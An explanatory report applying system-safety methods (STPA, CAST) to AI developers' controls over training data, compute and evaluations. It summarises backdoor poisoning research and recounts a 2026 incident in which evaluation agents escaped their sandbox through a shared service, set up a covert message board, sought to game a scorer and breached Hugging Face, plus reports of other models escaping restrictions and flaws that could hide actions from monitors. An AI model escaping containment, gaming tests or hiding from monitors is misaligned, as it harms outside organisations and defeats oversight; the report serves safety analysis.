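Outsiders usually cannot interview staff at a leading AI company, so Carlucci and colleagues worked from published documents. They analysed them with STECA, a method Fleming set out in a 2015 MIT thesis. STECA starts from a *concept of operations*, a description of who will control what. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate.

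AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic developer. They combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the companies' reports on particular models and with two laws, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. They recorded each control relationship in a table much like the one above and marked each element as explicit, implied or absent. They left gaps unfilled, except where a practice is so common in the industry that its omission from a document does not suggest that the developer lacks it.

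The generic developer has 15 controllers, of which six are human and nine are software. The human controllers include an executive safety officer, the staff who review code, a small team that audits flagged sessions, and any employee who reports worrying behaviour by a model. Four of the software controllers are infrastructure, such as the sandboxes that limit what an agent can reach. The other five are AI systems, including one that monitors the coding agents' sessions, one that discards most of the monitor's alerts, and one that reviews code before a human does. The board of directors is not on the list, although the concept of operations mentions board-level safety oversight.

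These controllers appear in a table of 21 control relationships, from which Carlucci and colleagues derived about 50 items concerning completeness or consistency. The documents are fairly detailed about access controls, sandboxes, monitoring and code review. Most of the completeness items in these areas are about whether there is enough of a control, for example whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. The documents contain much less about who sets the policies and who coordinates the teams.

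### Commands with nobody's name on them

Four control actions in the table have no named controller: maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls, and reporting safety incidents to the regulator. The risk assessment includes quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires. The same law requires incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

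Carlucci and colleagues could identify the automated mechanisms that control access, restrict an agent's commands, test security-relevant code and confine agents to sandboxes, but not who writes the rules that these mechanisms enforce. For example, if an agent may run only commands on an approved list, engineers might keep adding commands to save time. Each addition may be reasonable, and the mechanism will enforce the longer list just as it enforced the original. Code reviewers look at one change at a time and may never notice how far the list has grown, so somebody has to be responsible for the list as a whole.

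The invented developer has this problem too. Its data team sets the threshold of the data filter, but nobody in the table sets the threshold of the output filter. That filter could work perfectly and still let through answers that the release board wanted it to block.

Carlucci and colleagues found a named authority for widening deployment but none for narrowing it. This imbalance is most likely to cause delay, because staff who want to pull a model back, unlike those who want to expand its use, must first find out who has the authority to do it.

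One entry in Carlucci and colleagues' table complicates this finding. It gives the executive safety officer authority over scaling decisions, including whether to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. Read literally, this lets the officer narrow a deployment as well as widen it. The entry is consistent with the finding if scaling decisions are made in advance and what is missing is the power to restrict a model already in use, which has a separate entry with no controller. They do not explain this, so it is safer to claim only that the public documents assign nobody the job of pulling back a running model when confidence in it falls.

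Another gap is that five of the 21 relationships have no stated feedback, including the only two decisions assigned to the executive safety officer. The inputs to the automated monitors are better documented. An outsider can learn what information a first-stage monitor receives about a coding session, but not what the officer receives before allowing a model into use without a full audit.

### Missing from the documents or from the company

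Carlucci and colleagues stress that none of these gaps proves a real company lacks the controller. The quarterly summaries and incident reports quite likely have an undisclosed owner, since a company covered by SB 53 needs somebody to produce them. The case for disclosure is also strongest for these documents, because outsiders should be able to check that a company is meeting a legal duty.

Because the generic developer combines documents from several companies, a control that appears in it may exist at only one of them. A gap means that the search did not find the control in any company's documents, so it is better evidence about what the industry publishes, provided that the search was thorough. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help parse the concept of operations and check their findings, and reviewed its output by hand.

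A further step is designed to compare the requirements from the table with outside evidence, such as research on monitoring, investigative reporting and accounts from whistleblowers. An analyst marks each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown, and every "unknown" becomes a request for the company to disclose the missing information. Some of these requests would be easy to meet. For example, publishing the job title of the person who can pause a model would reveal little to an attacker, though a company may have good reasons to keep the weaknesses of its monitoring secret.

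An analyst inside the company can find out who controls what by asking staff. Mylius recommends a pilot in which one or two people build the control structure from conversations with staff who know the system and how the company deploys it. At the invented developer, they could start with the output filter and ask who last changed its threshold, who approved the change, and what information the approver had at the time.

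## Data intake

The invented developer's data team decides what the model learns from, but the only feedback it receives is the share of documents that the data filter discards. To find out what else the team needs to know, an analyst can treat the *training corpus*, the body of text and images that a training run uses, as a controlled process, just as the wheel brakes are a controlled process for Autobrake. Five control actions cover most of the work:

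| Control action | Controller | Feedback the controller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a source | Data team | Where the documents come from, who can change them, and what a check of their contents found |
| Filter documents | Data filter, at a threshold the data team sets | Samples of what the filter kept as well as what it discarded |
| Label examples | Contract workers or a labelling program | How often two labellers disagree; results of spot checks |
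| Remove a document | Data team | Complaints and notices from outside; a list of the copies and training runs that include the document |
| Stop collecting from a source | Data team | Number of problem documents found in each source |

The discard share gives the team part of what it needs for one of these actions and almost nothing for the other four.

A corpus can also change without a command from anyone at the company. A website's owner may edit its pages after the team has admitted the site, and downloading a dataset of links retrieves whatever is at those addresses that day. Some of the text may even come from the model being trained. A check made at admission can therefore be out of date by the time training starts.

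### DeepSTPA and the stages before deployment

Before 2023, hardly any STPA study had looked at this part of the pipeline. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine-learning components, most often self-driving vehicles. All 31 modelled the system in operation, but only two also modelled its development. Qi and colleagues consider this a serious gap because the cause of a failure may lie in the data or the training. If a car's vision system misses pedestrians at night, for example, an analysis of the car in operation can identify the wrong signal but not the person who forgot to collect night-time images.

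DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA, keeps the usual steps but expands the control structure in two ways. First, it covers the machine-learning lifecycle through data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. Each stage has its own control loops, with developers as controllers, and passes its output to the next. Data from a system in use can start a new round of preparation, so an analyst can trace a fault in operation back to a decision about data. Second, it covers the inside of the network, where the analyst examines individual layers. DeepSTPA also divides the "provides it" type of unsafe control action (UCA) into wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed actions.

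The published case study covers an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The developer designs the simulated traffic situations and a *reward function*, which scores the system's actions, instead of preparing a conventional dataset. One unsafe control action (UCA) is "incomplete reward function design", in which the developer leaves out a secondary goal and the trained system then sends the wrong signals to the brakes. An analyst who knows that such systems learn whatever the reward function scores can identify this problem before training.

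The evidence that DeepSTPA improves on ordinary STPA is weak. Qi and colleagues compared it with an earlier analysis that covered only the sensors, controller and actuators of a braking system, and rated the results themselves. They judged that DeepSTPA identified hazards "comprehensively" and the earlier analysis only "partially", but a larger control structure will always produce more UCAs. They also claim that the original STPA cannot find errors such as the incomplete reward function. The earlier analysis could not, but STPA has always let analysts include development within the system boundary. Their UCA also omits the controller and context, so an engineer would have to rewrite it before turning it into a constraint.

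Later work has mostly continued in the first direction. Rismani and colleagues drew a separate control diagram for data processing in their text-to-image case. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied a modified STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails, and used a language model to suggest losses and hazards for the analysis. The app's developers use an existing model, so they make no decisions about its training data. A company in this position depends on its supplier's data decisions. The control action that Hong and colleagues analysed was changing the model or its instructions.

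### Unsafe ways to admit and remove data

None of the invented developer's four losses covers harm to people whose pictures the company holds without leaking them, so the analysts add this as a fifth. Three hazards concern the corpus:

- **D-1:** The corpus contains material that is illegal to hold or that harms the people who appear in it.
- **D-2:** When training starts, the corpus contains documents that an outsider planted to change the model's behaviour.
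- **D-3:** The corpus lacks material that the model needs for an intended use.

The next table applies the four types of UCA to admitting a source (A) and removing a document (R). The data team is the controller in every row.

| UCA | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Knowledge of models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | Not provided | Does not admit any source on children's medicine when the model will answer parents' medical questions | D-3 | General |
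| A-2 | Provided | Admits a source that contains illegal images | D-1 | None |
| A-3 | Provided | Admits a source that contains planted documents | D-2 | General |
| A-4 | Too early | Admits a source of images before anyone has compared it with lists of known illegal images | D-1 | None |
| A-5 | Lasts too long | Continues to admit pages from a website after an attacker has taken it over | D-2 | General |
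| R-1 | Not provided | Does not remove an illegal image that is in the corpus | D-1 | None |
| R-2 | Provided | Removes harmless documents that an intended use depends on | D-3 | General |
| R-3 | Too late | Removes planted documents after a training run has used them | D-2 | General |
| R-4 | Stops too soon | Removes an illegal image from the main corpus but not from the company's other copies | D-1 | None |

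A-5 applies only to sources from which the company collects data continuously, because this type of UCA depends on an action's duration and a single download has none.

Readers can understand the D-1 entries without knowing how models work, because a company that holds illegal images can harm the people in them even if it never trains a model.

The other entries rest on general knowledge of how data affects models, not on forecasts of how this particular model will behave. A model tends to do badly on subjects missing from its training data, and planted documents can change its behavior. This knowledge can be wrong or go out of date, so the analysts should record the evidence for each of these entries. A-1 also depends on the company naming an intended use.

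### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a text description. The non-profit LAION compiled it, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched it for child sexual abuse material for the Stanford Internet Observatory. He compared *hashes*, short fingerprints computed from image files, with those of known illegal images, and used similarity searches and classifiers to find more candidates. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that he found 3,226 suspected instances and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION distributed only links, but a developer who downloaded the images would have possessed the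 illegal ones.

The control action is filtering. LAION (2023) stated that it had developed filters to remove illegal content and applied them before releasing its datasets. It lacked feedback on what the filters had missed, which it could have obtained by comparing hashes of its images with the lists that child-protection organisations keep. After Thiel's Stanford report, LAION made this comparison using about 16 million hashes, removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough (LAION, 2024). It had already computed hashes of its own images in early 2023 to stop anyone from slipping false images into the dataset, so it had one of the two sets of hashes it needed months before Thiel's report.

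404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders showed, as early as 2021, that they were aware of the possibility of such images. An analyst could have written down D-1 then without knowing anything about Stable Diffusion.

The feedback eventually came from outside. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that he began investigating after a tip from somebody in the field, because another researcher had seen suspicious keywords in the image descriptions. LAION says it learned of the findings from the press a day before publication. It then withdrew its datasets but had no control action for copies that others had already downloaded. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes open datasets with no central host as hard to clean. LAION later released a corrected list, which holders of old copies can use to identify what to delete.

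Google had better feedback when it built its image generator, Imagen, using a LAION dataset. An audit of the data found pornographic images and racist slurs, and Google decided in 2022 not to release Imagen to the public (Fortune, 2023).

The illegal images' effect on the models trained on them is less clear. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, the Stanford report says that they probably had some influence but not necessarily a drastic one. D-1 does not depend on the size of this effect. But a developer who wants to prevent a model from generating such images needs to know generally how training data affect output, and recent evidence is discouraging. Cretu et al. (2025) studied a much stricter filter, meant to remove every image of a child from the training data. Current detectors missed some, and even a small remainder was enough for the model to generate a harmless test subject, a child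 wearing glasses, after only a few more attempts than an unfiltered model needed.

A company can make the comparison LAION lacked and still lack feedback, as Amazon did. In a letter to US senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that in 2025 it had detected 1,098,047 possible instances of child sexual abuse material in its training data and removed them all before training. It reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. An official there called the reports "inactionable" because they contained almost no information about where the material came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon replied that it had obtained the data from external sources and did not have those details. Without them, a data team can delete an image but cannot tell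 which source to stop collecting from.

Amazon's later human review found that 99.60% of the detections were false positives, leaving 4,376 confirmed items. Amazon had deliberately set its threshold to flag too much rather than too little. Such a threshold reduces the risk of R-1 but increases that of R-2, although a million harmless items may be a small loss in a very large corpus. Amazon has since withdrawn the mistaken reports, improved its detection and supplied web addresses for the confirmed material where it had them.

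### Planted documents and misleading percentages

The evidence behind the D-2 entries has changed considerably since 2025. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated how many planted documents it takes to give a language model a *backdoor*, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular phrase appears in the input. The researchers were mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They chose a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure and does little harm.

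Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Larger models received proportionally more clean text. Each corpus also contained 100, 250 or 500 documents planted to create a backdoor, and they repeated every combination three times. The backdoor did not work at any size with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models.

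Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison. If success depends instead on the number of poisoned documents, a larger corpus gives no extra protection and offers an attacker more places to plant them.

Here, the control action is admitting a source, and the missing feedback is the number of its documents that an outsider could have written or changed. The hypothetical developer's data team cannot infer this number from the share of documents the filter discards, because that share would barely change even if the filter caught all 250 documents.

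Anthropic says it is unclear whether the study's result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, so 250 is not a general safety threshold. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since found that backdoors can survive such training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that capability tests on ordinary inputs do not reveal them. For *fine-tuning*, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the number of planted examples, rather than their share of the data, again mattered. These models are small by current standards, but the results make it risky to rely on later training or routine tests to catch what the data team missed.

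Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to act first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. The developer can use this advantage only if it has kept the data, and inspection is much easier if it also knows where each document came from.

### From an unsafe admission to a requirement

In A-3, the data team admits a source that contains planted documents. In one possible loss scenario, an outsider adds a few hundred documents to a public website from which the company collects text. The data filter looks for spam and abusive language, so it lets them through. The data team sees that the filter discarded the same share of text as last month, concludes that the website is clean and admits the new pages. After the model's release, the trigger phrase appears in a customer's files, and the model runs a command that damages the customer's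 computer.

Nothing has broken in this scenario. The discard share is accurate, but it does not measure what the team needs to know. Two requirements follow:

- *Before admitting a source that outsiders can edit, the data team must have its contents checked for planted documents, however small the source's share of the corpus.*
- *The data team must record the origin of every document, so that it can find and remove the others from the same source if one proves to be planted.*

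The second requirement is mostly record-keeping. The first is much harder to meet, because nobody can read a whole corpus and an automatic check may miss poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues call for defences that work at this scale and cite research on backdoors whose target behaviour never appears in the training data. A filter might not catch these backdoors at all, so the company also has to look for backdoors in the finished model.

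An analyst who wrote the first requirement in 2024 might sensibly have exempted any source that supplied less than 0.1% of the corpus, the share used in an earlier poisoning study. Souly and colleagues later found that 250 documents were enough to poison the largest models they trained, for which 0.1% of the text is roughly 600 times as much. The analyst would then have had to remove the exemption, but could have kept the requirement to compare images with lists of known illegal material unchanged.

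## Compute access and training runs

The invented developer's control structure does not give anyone the job of deciding what a training run can reach. Whoever sets up the machines decides by default whether they have an internet connection. The gap also affects *evaluations*, test runs that measure what a model can do, which may use the same machines for riskier tasks. To close it, the company adds a platform team, which looks after the machines and networks, and a duty officer, who is on call at all hours. It now has six control actions to analyse:

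| Control action | Controller | Feedback the controller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate compute | Compute allocators | Purpose of the run; total compute planned for the model |
| Grant network access | Platform team | Every service the run can reach, and everything those services can reach |
| Start a run or evaluation | Training team | Access granted; safeguards in force; name of the duty officer |
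| Pause | Duty officer | Alerts about the run; what the run has permission to do |
| Resume | Training team | Cause of the pause; evidence that the remedy works |
| Stop | Duty officer | As for a pause, plus a list of other runs that use the same model |

After a pause, the company still has everything it needs to continue the run. Pausing by mistake therefore does less harm than stopping by mistake, so a duty officer who is unsure can reasonably pause first and investigate afterwards.

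### Unsafe ways to start and stop a run

Four hazards matter here:

- **T-1:** A run can reach systems that its tasks do not require.
- **T-2:** A run continues while exceeding its permitted limits.
- **T-3:** The safeguards around a run are too weak for the model's capabilities.
- **T-4:** Work that the company needs is at a standstill for no safety reason.

The UCAs include the following:

| UCA | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
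|---|---|---|---|
| Start-1 | Not provided | The training team does not start an evaluation of a new model's hacking skills before the model gets access to company code | T-3 |
| Start-2 | Provided | The training team starts a hacking evaluation with the model's safeguards off while the machines have an indirect route to the internet | T-1 |
| Start-3 | Too early | The training team starts a run before the platform team has tested the network limits against the latest version of the model | T-3 |
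| Stop-1 | Not provided | The duty officer does not stop a run that is attacking the company's own systems | T-2 |
| Stop-2 | Provided | The duty officer stops a run that is within its limits | T-4 |
| Stop-3 | Too late | The duty officer stops a run after it has sent private data to an outside server | T-2 |
| Stop-4 | Stops too soon | The duty officer stops one run but not the others that are exceeding their limits in the same way | T-2 |
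| Resume-1 | Too early | The training team resumes an evaluation before anyone has established how the model exceeded its limits | T-1 |

Start-2 may look like a command that no sensible company would give. But developers have a good reason to switch off safeguards in a hacking evaluation, because they want to know what the model could do without them. The danger comes from combining that choice with outside access. One requirement is that *before a run starts, the platform team must list every service it can reach and close any indirect route to the internet that its tasks do not need.*

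Mylius also lists a shutdown of his research agent that continues after staff have investigated the problem and taken the necessary action. A training pause could also last too long, which would fall under T-4.

### Legal duties triggered by planned compute

Some legal duties depend on how much compute a developer plans to use. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so this duty can arise before training ends. California's SB 53 covers developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model.

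The compute allocators already have the figures they need. The total number of operations, *C*, is roughly

*C = n × r × u × t*

where *n* is the number of chips, *r* is the peak number of operations per second for each chip, *u* is the fraction of that peak achieved in practice, and *t* is the running time in seconds. Suppose a run uses 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% of that speed for 30 days. The total is about 2 × 10²⁵, or twice the European threshold.

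This yields another UCA: *The compute allocators grant time that will take a model past 10²⁵ operations without informing the staff who notify the Commission.* The Act counts cumulative compute, so several modest grants could together cross the threshold, and the allocators need a running total for each model.

Under these laws, a duty can come into force before anyone knows how a model will behave. However, compute is only a rough guide to danger. The most serious AI incident of July 2026 began in an evaluation. Evaluations do not trigger the thresholds, whatever the model can access during the test, because the thresholds count only training compute.

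### The Hugging Face incident

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The test machines had no direct internet connection but could use a shared service that supplied software packages. An experimental research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

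The main events, as described in *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving messages for one another on the shared service, and some reach the internet. An internal team notices examples of both. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advise that OpenAI need not stop it. |
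| 4–6 July | The shared service fails. Responders discover that somebody has taken administrator control of it, rebuild it and restrict its use. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
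| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to start stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had already cut off the agents' access on 13 July, as Dubach notes in a blog post drawing on the company's account.

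*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

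OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions online to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks. They had found a way to generate the answers but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and passed.

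The relevant constraint is that an evaluation must not be able to reach Hugging Face's private systems. This constraint is the same whether the agents were after the answers or the scorer, so an analyst did not need to predict the attack to write it. It is hard to see how any analyst could have predicted that a mistaken belief about a scoring program would lead to an attack on another company.

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues believe that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response, so OpenAI's report is the main evidence about who could have stopped the agents and why nobody did.

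### Who could have stopped it

CAST, the STAMP method for investigating accidents, is designed for this kind of question. Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides an investigation into five parts: collecting the basic facts, modeling the control structure, examining what each controller did, looking for flaws in the structure as a whole, and recommending improvements. When investigators examine a controller, they assume that people were trying to do their jobs well, and ask what those people knew and why their decisions seemed sensible at the time. Investigators who conclude that "the on-call staff should have stopped the evaluation" would then ask why letting it continue seemed reasonable to the staff.

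The partial CAST analysis below is original, and neither OpenAI nor METR has published it. It uses the facts in OpenAI's report, but its explanations of what staff believed are inferences.

The first decision to examine is the advice of 27 June. The on-call staff had useful feedback, because responders had already linked the activity to the evaluation and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board. Letting the run continue was an instance of Stop-1. A likely reason is that a hacking evaluation is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack. Without a clear definition of what the agents were allowed to attack, the staff could not tell from an alert whether the agents had gone too far. OpenAI has since promised to define which behaviours require escalation.

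OpenAI also promised to clarify who may decide to pause or terminate such activity. Carlucci and colleagues found no public document that named a controller with that power. OpenAI's promise suggests that the assignment was also unclear inside at least one company.

The second decision was to resume the evaluations on 7 July, an instance of Resume-1. Responders had removed the agents' access and blocked the flaw they had used. But the incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though other staff had noticed it in May and June. They seem to have treated the problem as a faulty service that they had repaired. However, the research model had trained while agents were using the message board and reaching the internet, and the repairs did not change what it had learned. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

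A third decision, on 17 July, concerned where to look for the attacker. Hugging Face had described an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but OpenAI approached it as a customer whose data might have leaked. OpenAI's process model apparently did not yet include the company as a possible source of the attack. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere.

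OpenAI therefore did not stop the attack while it was happening. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was not running this monitoring on these evaluations at the time. The estimate may be right, but the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

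METR has since recommended independent root-cause investigations of AI incidents. According to The Decoder, the questions include which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Analysts using CAST would ask the organisation similar questions, such as why reports of the message board did not reach the people who decided to resume the evaluations.

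### Foresight and hindsight

An analyst could have written Start-2, Stop-1 and Stop-3 before the first agent posted a message. OpenAI had designed the shared service to fetch packages for the test machines, so a control diagram would have shown an indirect connection to the internet. OpenAI also knew it was testing hacking skills with safeguards off. Its report lists uncontrolled outbound traffic among the risks that the network controls were meant to address. The company had therefore identified the hazard but misjudged whether those controls would hold against these models. Carlucci and colleagues' constraints require this comparison between capability and safeguards, but STPA does not provide its result.

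Mylius provides some evidence that does not depend on hindsight. In September 2025, he listed an agent that creates unauthorised communication channels as a hazard. One of his UCAs was an agent using file storage to carry information across memory resets. His scenario involved a research agent leaving notes for itself, which is much simpler than 1,200 agents organising an attack. But a team that had written this UCA might have asked whether agents could also leave notes for one another.

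Other UCAs became easier to write after the early warnings. One is *The training team starts an evaluation that includes impossible tasks while agents can write to a shared service.* On 8 May, an agent with an impossible training task tried to break out through the shared service. Before May, an analyst might have considered such tasks a waste of computing time. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

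An analyst working in June would probably not have thought of everything that seems obvious now. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the service. The corresponding UCA is that *the duty officer stops a run but does not remove what it left for later runs to find*. A careful security engineer might have thought of this UCA beforehand, but it is much easier to write after reading the report. The same is true of the UCA that a company does not check its own agents when another company reports an attack by an AI.

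Anyone who knows how the incident ended can pick the entries that match it from a long list of unsafe control actions. A fairer test would give analysts only the documents available in early May and count how many unsafe control actions they wrote besides the matching ones.

### Misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed a related problem on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of which dated back to April.

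The choice of constraints depends on whether a hazard resembles the weekend training run or OpenAI's July incident. The weekend run had a misconfiguration, a mistake that somebody can find before the Start command by comparing the settings with the intended ones. OpenAI's settings blocked direct access to the internet, but the agents found an indirect route, so OpenAI also needed to judge how strong its barrier was.

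Both companies' control structures shared a weakness in that they did not include the organisations their agents attacked. These organisations had no authority over the evaluations and no warning that they were taking place. A developer cannot rely on such organisations for feedback, although Hugging Face's disclosure gave OpenAI some of what it needed.

### Pauses and restarts

The events of 7 July show that a Resume command needs as much analysis as a Stop command. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another case, in which a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways when staff used it internally. OpenAI withdrew access and restored it, in limited form, only after it had used the failures to design new tests, improved the model's alignment, introduced monitoring of whole sessions and given users more control.

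After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept the largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about the models' behaviour and the safeguards. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

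OpenAI also changed its rule for responding to the most serious alerts. If monitoring indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams must try to determine within 30 minutes whether the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The new rule requires evidence that it is safe to continue, whereas in June the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

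This is a substantial improvement, though an analyst would still ask which of the three teams gives the Pause command if they disagree. Monitoring also requires substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what it takes to run the monitored models.

Another pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the start of the pause to 2 September, but 20 September is more likely because OpenAI said that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

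During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its network restrictions and set teams of agents to attack them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that these agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It also said that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out other routes.

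The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

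Anthropic also slowed its work. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The Greek news site InfoCom (2026), citing TechCrunch, later reported that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said this delay was unrelated to any safety incident. A company may pause for many reasons, so the number of pauses is a poor measure of how well its stopping authority works.

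### What OpenAI wants developers to show before a run continues

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI published guidelines on what a developer should document before continuing a run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that every advanced reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

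The guidelines cover the model's training, the barriers around it and the monitoring of its actions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that developers:

- clean up the training tasks, partly by hand, and penalise models that exploit the test environment;
- track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that would block the run;
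- attack the barriers, and every service the model could touch, to find weaknesses;
- keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter;
- monitor the run live, with an alert to an on-call person and an automatic pause.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for a run should answer for its safety case and any incident response in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should be able to trace where else they have used a misaligned model, for example to produce data or grade other models.

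Several of these recommendations address UCAs in the table above. Testing every service the model can access makes Start-2 less likely, and the automatic pause covers a form of Stop-1 in which the duty officer never sees the alert. The pause would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when staff saw the alert and judged that the run could continue. Tracing other uses of the model helps with Stop-4. After July's incident, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family by 23 July, then found another version six days later.

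Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would be far better than current practice (*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, while the July attack took place during an evaluation. Another limitation is that a safety case can address only the hazards its writers have thought of. Mylius argues that without a systematic search for hazards, nobody can be highly confident that a safety case has missed nothing important. STPA could provide such a search, and its control structure would show whether the managers with a veto receive the information they need to use it.

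OpenAI's later, broader policy, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), requires a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal use and then to external release. It also commits OpenAI to training its most advanced models without live internet access, a stricter limit than the one proposed for the weekend training run. An internal group of safety leaders "may" review the decisions and a board committee may oversee them, so an analyst would want to know which decisions they must review.

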